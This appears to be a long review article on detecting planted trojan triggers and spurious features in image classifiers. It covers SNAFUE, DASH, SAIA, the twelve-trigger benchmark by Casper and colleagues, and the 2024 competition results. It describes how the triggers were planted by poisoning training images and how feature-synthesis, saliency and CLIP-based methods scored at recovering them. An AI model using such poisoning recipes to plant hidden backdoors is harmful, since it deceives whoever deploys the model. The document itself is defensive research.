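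In other cases the ten images have nothing obvious in common, as happened with the patches that turned damselflies into dragonflies. Generating more synthetic patches might not help. Across 100 random pairs of classes, the natural patches were about equally successful whether SNAFUE used 4 synthetic patches or as many as 64, probably because the synthetic ones were largely redundant. Casper and colleagues conclude that a few are enough to run SNAFUE with little compute, but that redundant patches may leave some weaknesses undiscovered. Screening more natural candidates, however, raised the success rate.

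The last failure is ambiguity, where the images have too much in common. In SNAFUE's patches for turning a redbone into a vizsla, two reddish-brown breeds of dog, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appear in several images, so nobody can tell by looking which one matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that an altered image meant as an explanation should ideally change only one concept. Pasting in a whole photograph of a dog on a lawn changes several. An investigator could instead paste in the dog without its background and a plain piece of lawn separately.

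There may also be no interesting feature to find in such a case. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) notes that when a classifier distinguishes dog breeds poorly, its errors often come from underfitting or class confusion rather than from reliance on a misleading feature. SNAFUE's largest experiment used the classes that the network confused most, so some of its successes may reflect this general confusion.

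### Newer searches for natural counterexamples

Later methods search much larger collections of images or generate new ones. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) uses CLIP's neurons to identify objects that should push the model towards a wrong class, then generates pictures containing those objects. In a test that tried to make CLIP classify a ship as a truck, this method produced 5.7 successful images on average, while three simpler ways of choosing the objects produced none.

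The closest successor to SNAFUE is a method by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*. It looks for photographs in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. An optimiser adjusts the input $C$ of a diffusion model to produce an image $q(C)$ that minimises

$$-\log p\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid q(C)\big) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(q(C))\big)$$

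where $p$ is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and $p_{\text{det}}$ is a separate detector's confidence that the object is present. The second term stops the search from simply drawing the object, much like the disguise term that discourages pictures of the target class. DASH then uses CLIP to retrieve similar real photographs from ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection, and keeps those that mislead the model but in which the detector finds no object. For each of these, it retrieves 50 more neighbours to check that the error is systematic.

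Across three models and 380 objects, DASH found more than 950,000 such photographs. Some of the associations would be hard to guess, such as beads that lead a model to report a leopard. For one of the models, Augustin and colleagues checked ten photographs of each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% and its presence was ambiguous in another 7.8%, so most of the errors are real. The method's advantage over pasting is that every final image is an ordinary photograph. Its disadvantage is that a photograph contains many things, and finding similar photographs that cause the same error doesn't show which of their shared contents is responsible.

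Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, edit photographs instead of retrieving them. A language model that can see images proposes a change of background, weather, or material and colour. An image editor makes the change, and the classifier's scores guide the next proposal. The language model also checks that the edit has preserved the main object. With at most 100 classifications per photograph, this method caused errors on 78% to 98% of photographs, depending on the classifier.

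Their more interesting check applies the same written instructions to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. The classifiers got 42% to 44% of these wrong on average, compared with 27% to 31% for instructions from a much simpler search. The difference suggests that some of the instructions describe a weakness across the whole class. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because they appear to include photographs that the classifiers got wrong before any edit, whereas SNAFUE's success rate subtracts those errors. The search also accepts any wrong answer, so it isn't suited to finding what makes a network output "cicada" specifically.

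*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an automated agent that states a hypothesis in words and then tries to refute it. SAIA uses a language model that can generate and edit images and read the network's scores. After the agent settles on an explanation, for example that a network recognises teachers by their classrooms, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for pictures of teachers with and without classrooms. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, the agent revises its explanation and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds. Everything except the proposed attribute varies within each set, so an accidental detail is less likely to mislead the agent than if it relied on a single pasted photograph.

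Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 systems with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the image has no beach. SAIA described these dependencies better than versions of it that did not check their conclusions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on how well the image generator can draw the proposed attribute, and that the language model's learned associations may limit which hypotheses it generates. SAIA did somewhat worse on dependencies that run against common associations, and it would probably have the same difficulty with an unexpected trigger.

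Systems that depended on two attributes were harder still. Li and colleagues built five that required both attributes and five that accepted either one. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the systems that required both, but in only 20% of those that accepted either, probably because it stopped once it had found one. A network that outputs "cicada" for either an insect or a fork also accepts either of two attributes. SAIA's final check would not help much with such a network, because it compares pictures that all contain the target object, and a fork can trigger "cicada" with no insect in the picture.

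## How well each method recovered planted triggers

In 2023, Casper and colleagues made the network that outputs "cicada" for either an insect or a fork, as a benchmark for feature synthesis. They planted the fork trigger and eleven others in it. They then showed people the images that nine methods had produced and counted how often people picked the right trigger.

### Twelve triggers in one network

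The test network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned for two epochs (passes through the training set) after some of the training images were poisoned. Four of the triggers are patches, four are visual styles and four are everyday objects. The target classes were chosen at random.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
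| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
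| Apple | Object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The success rate is the share of validation images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

For each patch trigger, the researchers pasted a square of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture, into 1 in every 3,000 training images. They varied its position and colours, added noise, and blurred its edges so that the network would not just learn to look for sharp edges. For each style trigger, they repainted 1 in every 3,000 images with style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the textures of another. The object triggers required no change to the pictures. For example, the researchers used an object detector to find forks in the training photographs, and relabelled about 1 in every 1,500 photographs as "cicada".

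Eight of the triggers are universal, meaning they work on any image. The other four are class-universal and work only on images of one source class. For example, one is a green star that works only on wallets. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers paired each relabelled picture of a wallet and a green star with a picture of something else and a green star, which kept its original label.

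The poisoned images are a tiny share of the whole dataset, but the triggers are common within their target classes. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so 1 in 3,000 is about 430, while an average class has only 1,300 photographs of its own. After the poisoning, about a quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" contained the emoji. By the same calculation, about 40% of those labelled "cicada" contained what the detector took for a fork. In an interview with Casper, Filan objected that a search for images of a dog should normally produce a dog, even if a small share of the images labelled "dog" show something else. The objection is reasonable, and it fits Nguyen and colleagues' results for school buses, where a view that made up 2% of the class never appeared. But a trigger in a quarter of a class's images is much easier to recover.

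The fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper by Casper and colleagues had reported better results, with a loss of less than 2 points and success rates of at least 50% for three of the four objects. Casper told Filan that the object detector made mistakes and that objects like forks vary in shape, angle and position, both of which would lower the success rate.

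### From raw scores to recognition

Every method received the target class of each trojan and, where it could use them, photographs of the correct source class. Each method produced 100 images per trojan. A separate group of 100 contractors for each method saw the ten images with the lowest loss and chose which of eight options the images reminded them of. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers, and words for object triggers. A tenth group of 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Nobody took more than one survey, and a question with an obvious answer screened out people who weren't paying attention.

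Someone who guesses at random is right 12.5% of the time, so a raw score overstates how many people recognised the trigger. If a share $k$ of people recognise it and the rest guess evenly among the eight options, the expected score is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 0.125}{0.875}$$

The highest average score in the benchmark was 49%, which gives

$$k = \frac{0.49 - 0.125}{0.875} \approx 0.42$$

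MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* later set this 49% as the record to beat. The 2024 competition report by Casper and colleagues attributes it to the best method, but it came from the group that saw all nine methods' images. The best single method averaged 47%, or about 39% after the correction.

The correction is rough because people who don't recognise a trigger don't guess evenly among the options. In 25 of the 108 combinations of nine methods and twelve triggers, at most 4% of people chose the right answer. If everyone had guessed evenly, fewer than one combination would have scored that low on average. In these cases the images must have resembled a wrong option more than the right one.

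### Scores by method and by trigger

Four of the nine methods are feature visualisations. They combine two image parameterisations (rescaled Fourier coefficients and a CPPN) with two targets (the logit of the target class and ten units in the layer just before the logits). RFLA-Perturb, the original feature-level method, alters activations inside BigGAN, while RFLA-Gen fine-tunes BigGAN's weights. The figures below are the percentages of people who chose the right trigger.

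| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, target logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, target logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch made of pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
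| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

TABOR and both Fourier methods failed. The four best single methods were RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and the CPPN visualisation of the logit. The first three, which rely on BigGAN, led overall because of their results on object triggers, since the CPPN did better than all of them on patches.

The averages hide enormous differences between individual triggers:

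| Trigger | CPPN, target logit | Pixel patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
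| Wood grain | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Donut | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |

For each patch and object trigger, at least 69% of people identified the trigger from the best method's images, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance which method would work best. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen use the same generator and nearly the same loss, yet their scores on the same trigger differ by 32 percentage points on average. The largest gap is for the fork, which 98% of people recognised in RFLA-Perturb's images and 1% in RFLA-Gen's.

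Casper told Filan that RFLA-Gen's fork images looked something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle, with grey stripes resembling tines in the background. Most people answered "bowl". Casper thinks that someone used to feature visualisation might have paid more attention to the stripes and answered "fork". That is plausible, but Casper already knew the answer, which may have made the stripes seem more telling to him.

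Another run of RFLA-Gen might also have put the tines in the foreground. The survey used only one set of ten images for each method and trigger, so we can't separate the quality of a method from luck in a particular set. Repeating the survey with a second set of images from the same methods would show how much of the 32-point difference is luck.

A trigger's success rate does not predict how easily people recognise it. People recognised the object triggers, which work on only 31% to 43% of images, more often than the patch triggers, which work on over 90%. They hardly ever recognised the style triggers, which also have high success rates.

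Class-universal triggers may be harder to find than universal ones. Across the nine methods, people chose the right answer 43% of the time for the universal triggers (the emoji and the clownfish), but only 24% of the time for the class-universal ones (the star and the strawberry). This would make sense for feature visualisation, which uses no source images and so can't show that the star matters only on a wallet. But the comparison covers only two triggers of each kind, and the CPPN succeeded with the star.

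### Why the CPPN succeeded where Fourier images failed

The comparison between the two parameterisations is the closest the benchmark comes to a controlled experiment. Both used the same network, logit and software library, but the average was 12% with Fourier coefficients and 37% with a CPPN. The parameterisation or its default settings must therefore matter a great deal.

Maximising a logit does not by itself hide the trigger, although Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered the 2024 competition, found that it tended to obscure triggers behind a class's ordinary features. When people saw the CPPN's images for "cicada", 83% chose the fork, and 97% of those who saw its images for "bullfrog" chose the emoji. The CPPN was not trained on photographs, so the fork and the emoji can't have come from it.

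Nobody has tested why the Fourier images did so badly. The usual settings come from work on Inception-V1 and may suit a ResNet-50 poorly. Another possibility is that Fourier images contain the right feature but repeat it across the whole picture as a texture, while a CPPN produces a few large shapes that people can recognise. Running both parameterisations with a range of settings would help distinguish these explanations.

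Visualising inner units did worse than visualising the logit with a CPPN, but both averaged 12% with Fourier coefficients. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across several units, and that visualising ten units separately produces many irrelevant features. They did not test either explanation.

The way they chose the units may be a simpler reason. They doubled each unit's activation in turn on validation photographs and kept the ten units that raised the target's logit most on average. Because a logit is a weighted sum of these activations, a unit's average effect is its weight multiplied by its average activation, so this rule favours units that are often active. Suppose one unit responds to many kinds of insect, with an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, so its average effect is 0.1. Another responds only to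 forks. Its activation is 4 when a fork is present and its weight is 1, but if only 1 photograph in 1,500 contains a fork, its average effect is less than 0.003. The rule would rank the insect unit higher, even though the fork unit is the one the investigator needs to see. The problem is worse for an emoji that appears in no validation photograph.

Some of the inner visualisations also came out as plain grey images because the optimiser in the standard code failed on certain units. The low scores are therefore partly due to the software.

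### The mixed record of pixel patches

Pixel-based adversarial patches fall between the successes and the failures, and Casper and colleagues don't place them in either group. The method averaged only 30%, but it was the only single method to score well above chance on all four patch triggers. Its lowest score on these was 26%, for the emoji, while every other method scored 10% or less on at least one.

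This may be because the search closely matches how the researchers planted these triggers. Both place a small square at a random position in many different photographs, and a pixel search can in principle reproduce the planted square exactly. A photographic generator is not particularly likely to produce a flat green star. Pixel patches are therefore a sensible choice for someone who suspects that an attacker has planted a sticker trigger.

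They scored only 1% for the apple, 3% for the sandwich and 6% for the donut. An object trigger has no fixed pattern to reproduce, since no two sandwiches in the training photographs look the same. The search might settle on any texture that these photographs share, which could fool the network without looking like a sandwich. But this doesn't explain why 90% of people recognised the fork.

The answer options may have made the fork easier to identify. The alternatives were "car", "oven", "refrigerator", "bowl", "laptop", "faucet" and "stapler", so people could choose "fork" without being able to tell it from a spoon or a knife. A patch with a few long, thin shapes might have been enough. For the sandwich, all seven alternatives were also food, so a vague resemblance was less useful.

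### Does success follow what the generator can draw?

Casper told Filan that methods that are better at finding trojans usually have better priors, but that a trained generator might be little better for finding triggers than the dataset it was trained on.

The foods are the best evidence that the prior matters. For the apple, the sandwich and the donut, the three methods that use BigGAN averaged 82%, and the other six averaged 16%. Casper and colleagues chose objects that are not ImageNet classes, but ImageNet does have classes for Granny Smith apples, cheeseburgers and bagels. BigGAN therefore learned to draw things that look very much like three of the four objects.

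It seems unlikely that BigGAN drew the food without any help from the network. The target classes were "bucket", "cellphone" and "spoonbill", none of which normally involves food. A general tendency to draw food also wouldn't explain why people picked the sandwich when the other options included pizza, nachos and a waffle. The better explanation is that the trojaned network gave higher scores to images containing something like a sandwich, and BigGAN made it recognisable.

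The results for drawn graphics support the same conclusion. BigGAN has no class for an emoji or a green star. The CPPN's logit visualisations scored 97% on the emoji trigger and 73% on the star, beating all three methods that use BigGAN. SNAFUE scored only 4% on the star.

Other triggers do not fit the pattern. ImageNet has classes for strawberries and clownfish (labelled "anemone fish"), so BigGAN can draw both. Yet RFLA-Perturb scored 93% on the clownfish and 10% on the strawberry, while RFLA-Gen scored 10% on the clownfish and 69% on the strawberry. ImageNet also has a class for jaguars, but this helped neither method with the jaguar style. It has no class for forks, yet RFLA-Perturb scored 98% on the fork. Triggers that are easy to draw are evidently more likely to appear in a recognisable form, but they don't always do so.

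To test the prior's contribution directly, one could retrain the generator without certain classes while keeping the method and the planted triggers fixed. If RFLA-Perturb no longer found the sandwich trigger when BigGAN was trained without cheeseburgers, that would clearly show the prior's contribution. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise, which probably favours photographic priors overall. A method that recovers sandwich triggers well could still miss a trigger that doesn't resemble anything in a photograph.

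### Why nobody recovered the styles

Across all nine methods, people picked the right style 14% of the time, barely more than chance. A few individual scores were higher, such as TABOR's 45% for jellybeans, but Casper and colleagues suspect these are coincidences. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, and people forced to choose may pick the option whose texture is most like noise. TABOR's scores of 27% on styles and only 14% on everything else are consistent with this explanation.

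The survey had no control to test whether TABOR's 45% score for jellybeans reflected the trigger. A control could show people images that TABOR produced from a network without any trojan, with the same eight options. If 45% still chose jellybeans, the original score would not be evidence that TABOR had recovered the trigger.

The style trojans have success rates of 82% to 100%, so weak planting doesn't explain why they are hard to recover. A more obvious problem is that most of these methods search for the wrong kind of trigger. Pixel patches, both feature-level methods and SNAFUE insert a small square and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas a style changes every part of it. Casper and colleagues let TABOR's mask cover the entire image for the style trojans, but one fixed pattern still can't imitate a style.

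The same difficulty appears when the task is only to detect a trojan. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) compares networks with two types of trigger, small coloured polygons and Instagram filters applied to the whole picture, and reports that earlier detectors generally could not handle the filters. Its own method detects them by looking for unusual weights in the network's last layer, so it does not produce an image of the trigger.

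Patch size can't fully explain the failure to recover styles, because feature visualisation fills the entire image and failed too. The CPPN's logit visualisations averaged 6% on styles, which is below chance. A style may excite the network only in combination with the contents of a real photograph, or the class's ordinary features may be easier to synthesise. The entries in the 2024 competition didn't recover the styles either. The competition's report suggests that current techniques may be unable to interpret style triggers, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise them.

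The network may also have learned to detect subtle traces that style transfer leaves in a picture, rather than anything a person would recognise as jellybeans. The researchers blurred the edges of patches to guard against this kind of shortcut, but they describe no similar precaution for styles. The traces would have to differ between the four styles, since each style has its own target class, but this is quite possible. If the network did learn to detect these traces, even a perfect reconstruction of what it detects would not remind anyone of jellybeans.

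Checking this requires looking at the stylised images. Casper told Filan that style transfer removed most of the recognisable contents of some pictures and hardly changed others. When Filan asked to see the images, Casper said that neither they nor the code for planting the trojans was public, because the code could have revealed the secret triggers of the coming competition. A fairly simple experiment would be to show the network photographs of real jellybeans spread over a piggy bank and see whether it still outputs "ruler".

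### Pooling all nine methods

Casper and colleagues conclude from the pooled score of 49% that investigators should build a toolbox of methods instead of looking for a single best one. They acknowledge that the pooled score's lead over RFLA-Perturb is not statistically significant. The lead is about 1.3 points before rounding, with a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the twelve triggers as a sample from all the triggers someone might plant.

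The scores for individual triggers are a better argument for pooling. At least one individual method beat the pooled images on each of the twelve triggers. But the pooled images never scored below 35% on the eight patch and object triggers, while each individual method scored 10% or less on at least one of them. For someone who can't tell beforehand which method will work, avoiding a very low score matters more than a slightly higher average.

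Pooling images from different methods also has a drawback. If people had seen only the best method's images for each trigger, the average would have been 72%, compared with 49% for the pooled images. The 72% is an upper limit, because choosing the best method for each trigger requires knowing the results, but the gap suggests that unhelpful images distract people from the good ones. For the donut, the figure was 86% with RFLA-Gen's images alone and 45% with the pooled images. One improvement would be to test the object suggested by each method separately, by pasting in photographs of it, and then discard the objects that have no effect.

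### Saliency methods with the trigger in plain view

Saliency methods can't search for an unknown trigger, so Casper and colleagues gave them a much easier task. They pasted patch triggers into 100 photographs and applied 16 methods from the Captum software library. They then measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each method's map and the true location of the patch. They tested the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans.

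The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using any information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, beat it consistently. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten methods were not.

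The earlier version of the paper measured absolute differences instead of correlations, and most methods then did worse than a blank map. But a map can locate the trigger perfectly and still do worse than a blank one on this measure. The trigger covers about 8% of the picture, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map with a value of 1 across the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of about 0.09. Its correlation with the true location is 1, which makes correlation the fairer measure. Most saliency methods still did poorly when measured by correlation.

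Occlusion may have succeeded partly because, with this type of trigger, covering one compact square removes the whole cause of the error. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and errors that depend on several features at once.

They conclude that synthesis methods do more with less. This is a fair practical judgement, but the two sets of scores have no common scale. Saliency methods were scored by how well their maps correlated with the trigger's location, and synthesis methods by the share of people who chose the right answer. No one showed people the saliency maps and asked them to name the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt found that saliency methods were very good at distinguishing pictures with a trigger from those without one, so a map can be informative even if it highlights the wrong place.

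### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried scoring the methods with CLIP. CLIP encoded each synthesised image and each of the eight options, and a softmax turned their similarities into probabilities. A method's score was the probability of the right option, averaged over its ten images. For inner units, where each image shows a different unit, they used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently.

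CLIP did far worse than people. It averaged 13% over the nine methods, about the same as chance, while people averaged 29%. Its averages for individual methods ranged from 6% to 21%. When the trigger was a fork, CLIP gave the right answer a probability of at most 5% with every method, although almost everyone who saw RFLA-Perturb's images recognised the fork.

CLIP's highest scores are also misleading. It gave "sandwich" an average of 54% on the sandwich question, and at least 15% for every method. But for four of the methods, at most 12% of people chose the sandwich. CLIP apparently tends to score "sandwich" above the other seven foods when a picture is unclear, so its score depends heavily on which options are listed.

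The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP. People saw ten images at once and could look for common features, while CLIP scored each image separately. CLIP was also measured by the probability it gave the right option, which is stricter than counting correct choices. If it gives the right option 40% and each of the others less than 10%, it has in effect chosen correctly but scores only 40%. Casper and colleagues concluded that surveys of people were the best standard for the time being. Their result applies to a 2021 model and this procedure, and newer models that can examine all ten images together might do much better.

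### How much weight the scores can bear

With 100 people per question, the standard error of each score is at most 5 percentage points. Having only twelve triggers adds much more uncertainty. RFLA-Perturb leads the CPPN's logit visualisations by 10 points, but the difference varies so much between triggers that its standard error is also about 10 points. Another dozen triggers could easily reverse the order. RFLA-Perturb's lead over Fourier visualisation of the logit is 36 points, with a standard error of about 11, so more triggers are much less likely to reverse it. The benchmark therefore separates methods that work from methods that fail, but gives little evidence about how the best four rank. All twelve triggers are also in a single network, so the results may not hold for other architectures.

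Forced choice makes the scores hard to interpret in absolute terms. Casper described the scores to Filan as "a probable floor", because the contractors knew nothing about how the images were made and experts might interpret the images better. He had informally quizzed some colleagues, who typically got about two out of four right. But the format also raises the scores, because a real investigator has no list of eight options that is certain to include the answer, and must also work out which of 1,000 classes has a trojan. We don't know which effect is larger, so the scores may not be a floor.

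The survey also had no "none of these" option and no questions about classes without a trojan. It therefore measures how often people find a real trigger, but not how often they would report a trigger in a class that has none. An investigator examining all 1,000 classes would need both rates.

Casper and colleagues warn that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, citing *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). That paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and argues that without some such assumption, the difference between a planted trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. The assumption seems reasonable for an emoji that works 96% of the time, but less obvious for a fork that works 31% of the time. The forks also resemble an ordinary flaw because, as Casper pointed out to Filan, a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs will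 learn to associate forks with food in much the same way as this one learned to associate them with cicadas. The results for the objects are therefore probably the most relevant to real debugging, and they are also the most encouraging.

The three methods with the highest averages all came from the group that designed the benchmark. Nothing suggests that the researchers favoured them deliberately. They published all the images, left the judging to outsiders, and adjusted TABOR's settings for the new triggers. But people usually know best how to use their own methods, and feature visualisation ran on standard code that sometimes failed. RFLA-Gen has a further advantage because Casper and colleagues introduced it after seeing that feature-level patches did best on these same twelve triggers. A fairer test would use triggers that a method's developers have never seen.

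## The 2024 competition and its four secret triggers

Casper and colleagues also planted four undisclosed triggers when they built the benchmark network. From September 2023 to March 2024, they ran a public competition on the same network, with two challenges. One was to beat the record of 49% on the twelve known triggers. Each entry had ten images or captions per trigger, and 100 contractors took the same kind of eight-option test as before. MIT CSAIL offered $4,000 for a new record and refused entries made entirely with other people's code.

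The other challenge was to name the secret triggers "by any means necessary", with one guess each. Entrants had no list of options, so this was much closer to the strict task of finding a trigger, such as a fork, that nobody already suspects. They still knew the target classes and that each trigger was an everyday object that worked in any picture, and they could test a suspected trigger on the network before submitting it.

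The table shows the guesses, with wrong ones in italics. The percentages are the triggers' success rates.

| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" (24.2%) | Carrot → "drum" (32.2%) | Chair → "coho salmon" (17.6%) | Potted plant → "punching bag" (40.0%) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
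| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* | 1 |

Four of the five entries named the chair, which has the lowest success rate, while only three named the potted plant, which has the highest. Three of the five wrong guesses seem to describe the target class instead of the trigger: barrels and baskets look like drums, and boxing gloves are used with punching bags. Each of the four new methods is designed to get past the target's ordinary features.

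### Prototype Generation changes the objective

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) optimises pixels directly, without Fourier coefficients or a generator. It first adjusts a random image until the network assigns all classes roughly equal probability, then raises the target's logit, using a smoothness penalty and random transformations. Tagade and Rumbelow kept these priors weak because they wanted images that activate the network in the way photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues had found that ordinary visualisations fail to do this.

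By that standard the method works well. Across 11 ImageNet classes, the rank correlation between a prototype's activations and the average activations of its class was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the class. A synthetic image can match the average better than real photographs do because every photograph has peculiarities that move it away from the average, and an image made only of common features has none.

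This is awkward for finding triggers, though, because a fork in a minority of the "cicada" images is one of those peculiarities. For the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow therefore replaced logit maximisation, which tended to hide subtle features behind the class's strong ones, with an objective based on cosine similarity. They also rewarded the images for differing from each other. The competition report does not specify which vectors they compared. If they compared the network's logits $S$ with a vector that is 1 for the target class $c$ and 0 elsewhere, the objective would be

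$$\frac{S_c}{\|S\|}$$

Suppose an image of an insect gives "cicada", "cricket" and "grasshopper" logits of 20, 15 and 15, and an image of a fork gives them 8, 1 and 1. If "cicada" is the target and these are the only classes, logit maximisation gives the insect the higher score, but the cosine similarity between the logits and the one-hot target vector is 0.69 for the insect and 0.98 for the fork. The cosine objective therefore favours features that raise the target logit without raising those of similar classes, as a planted trigger does.

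The change helped only partly. Tagade and Rumbelow report that natural features still tend to dominate their images. They say that reliably capturing a trojan would probably require larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term, which they expect to make the method hard to use at scale.

### TextCAVs ranks words

A method can also skip the image and search for a word. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, measure how sensitive a class's logit is to any concept that a person can type in:

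1. Run ordinary photographs through both CLIP and the network under study.
2. Use the two sets of activations to train a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the network's, and another map $g$ in the opposite direction.
3. Encode a word $t$ with CLIP's text encoder $\Psi$ and apply $h$, which gives a direction $v_t = h(\Psi(t))$ among the network's activations.
4. Take the dot product of $v_t$ with the gradient of the class's logit.

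In the layer just before the logits, this gradient is simply the row of final weights $w_c$ for the class, so the sensitivity is

$$S_{t,c} = w_c \cdot h(\Psi(t))$$

Once $h$ is trained, testing another word takes one run of the text encoder and one multiplication. Training $h$ is harder for words than for photographs, because a word has no activations in an image classifier for $h$ to match. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a cycle loss, which requires $g(h(\Psi(t)))$ to be close to $\Psi(t)$. They used a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs for this in a later experiment on an ordinary ResNet-50. The photographs need not be labelled with the concept, but if none of them shows a fork, $h$ may well translate "fork" badly.

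A language model supplied the candidate words by listing things related to each ImageNet class. Ranking these words by a network's sensitivity to them usually puts unsurprising ones at the top. For "bullfrog" in the ordinary ResNet-50, the top words include "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle". The competition entry therefore ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean network was. Suppose the trojaned network's sensitivity for "cicada" is 0.90 to "insect" and 0.60 to "fork", and the clean network's is 0.88 and 0.05. "Insect" ranks first by the trojaned network's sensitivity alone, but "fork" ranks first by the difference between the networks, which is 0.55 for "fork" and 0.02 for "insect".

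A person can do the same job by trying words and ruling out those that obviously belong to the class. Nicolson and colleagues cite the four correct guesses as evidence that this approach could be used for interactive debugging.

They later planted a bias in a classifier of chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining example of atelectasis came with one. Then they ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports by their sensitivity for atelectasis. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. Only 2 were about atelectasis itself, compared with 28. A doctor could notice how few were about atelectasis without a second classifier for comparison. However, the bias was about as strong as a bias can be, and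 medical reports mention support devices constantly.

### FEUD describes a patch and redraws it

FEUD, the Carnegie Mellon team's method, starts by making an adversarial patch. It optimises the patch's pixels to raise the target class's probability, while penalising resemblance to that class and total variation, and rewarding contrast. A tool based on CLIP then captions the patch, and a diffusion model redraws it with the caption as its prompt. According to Moore and Shriver's code page, the user has to supply five typical images of the target class for the resemblance penalty. The default patch is 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the squares that Casper and colleagues planted.

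Reese and colleagues report FEUD's survey score for each trigger. The table lists these alongside the 2023 scores for plain pixel patches, which resemble FEUD's first stage.

| Trigger | Pixel patch, 2023 | FEUD, 2024 | What FEUD's caption describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 26% | 82% | A yellow object with a face |
| Clownfish | 54% | 92% | A clownfish in water |
| Green star | 63% | 45% | A green, star-shaped object |
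| Strawberry | 49% | 17% | A bitten piece of fruit |
| Jaguar style | 22% | 13% | A dog in the grass with a toy |
| Elephant skin style | 3% | 5% | A plate of food with bananas |
| Jellybeans style | 33% | 27% | A dog in a basket with a cake |
| Wood grain style | 14% | 5% | Birds on a branch |
| Fork | 90% | 85% | A fork on a plate |
| Apple | 1% | 3% | A person holding a blue and green object |
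| Sandwich | 3% | 88% | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato |
| Donut | 6% | 76% | Three donuts in a bag |
| **Average** | **30%** | **45%** | |

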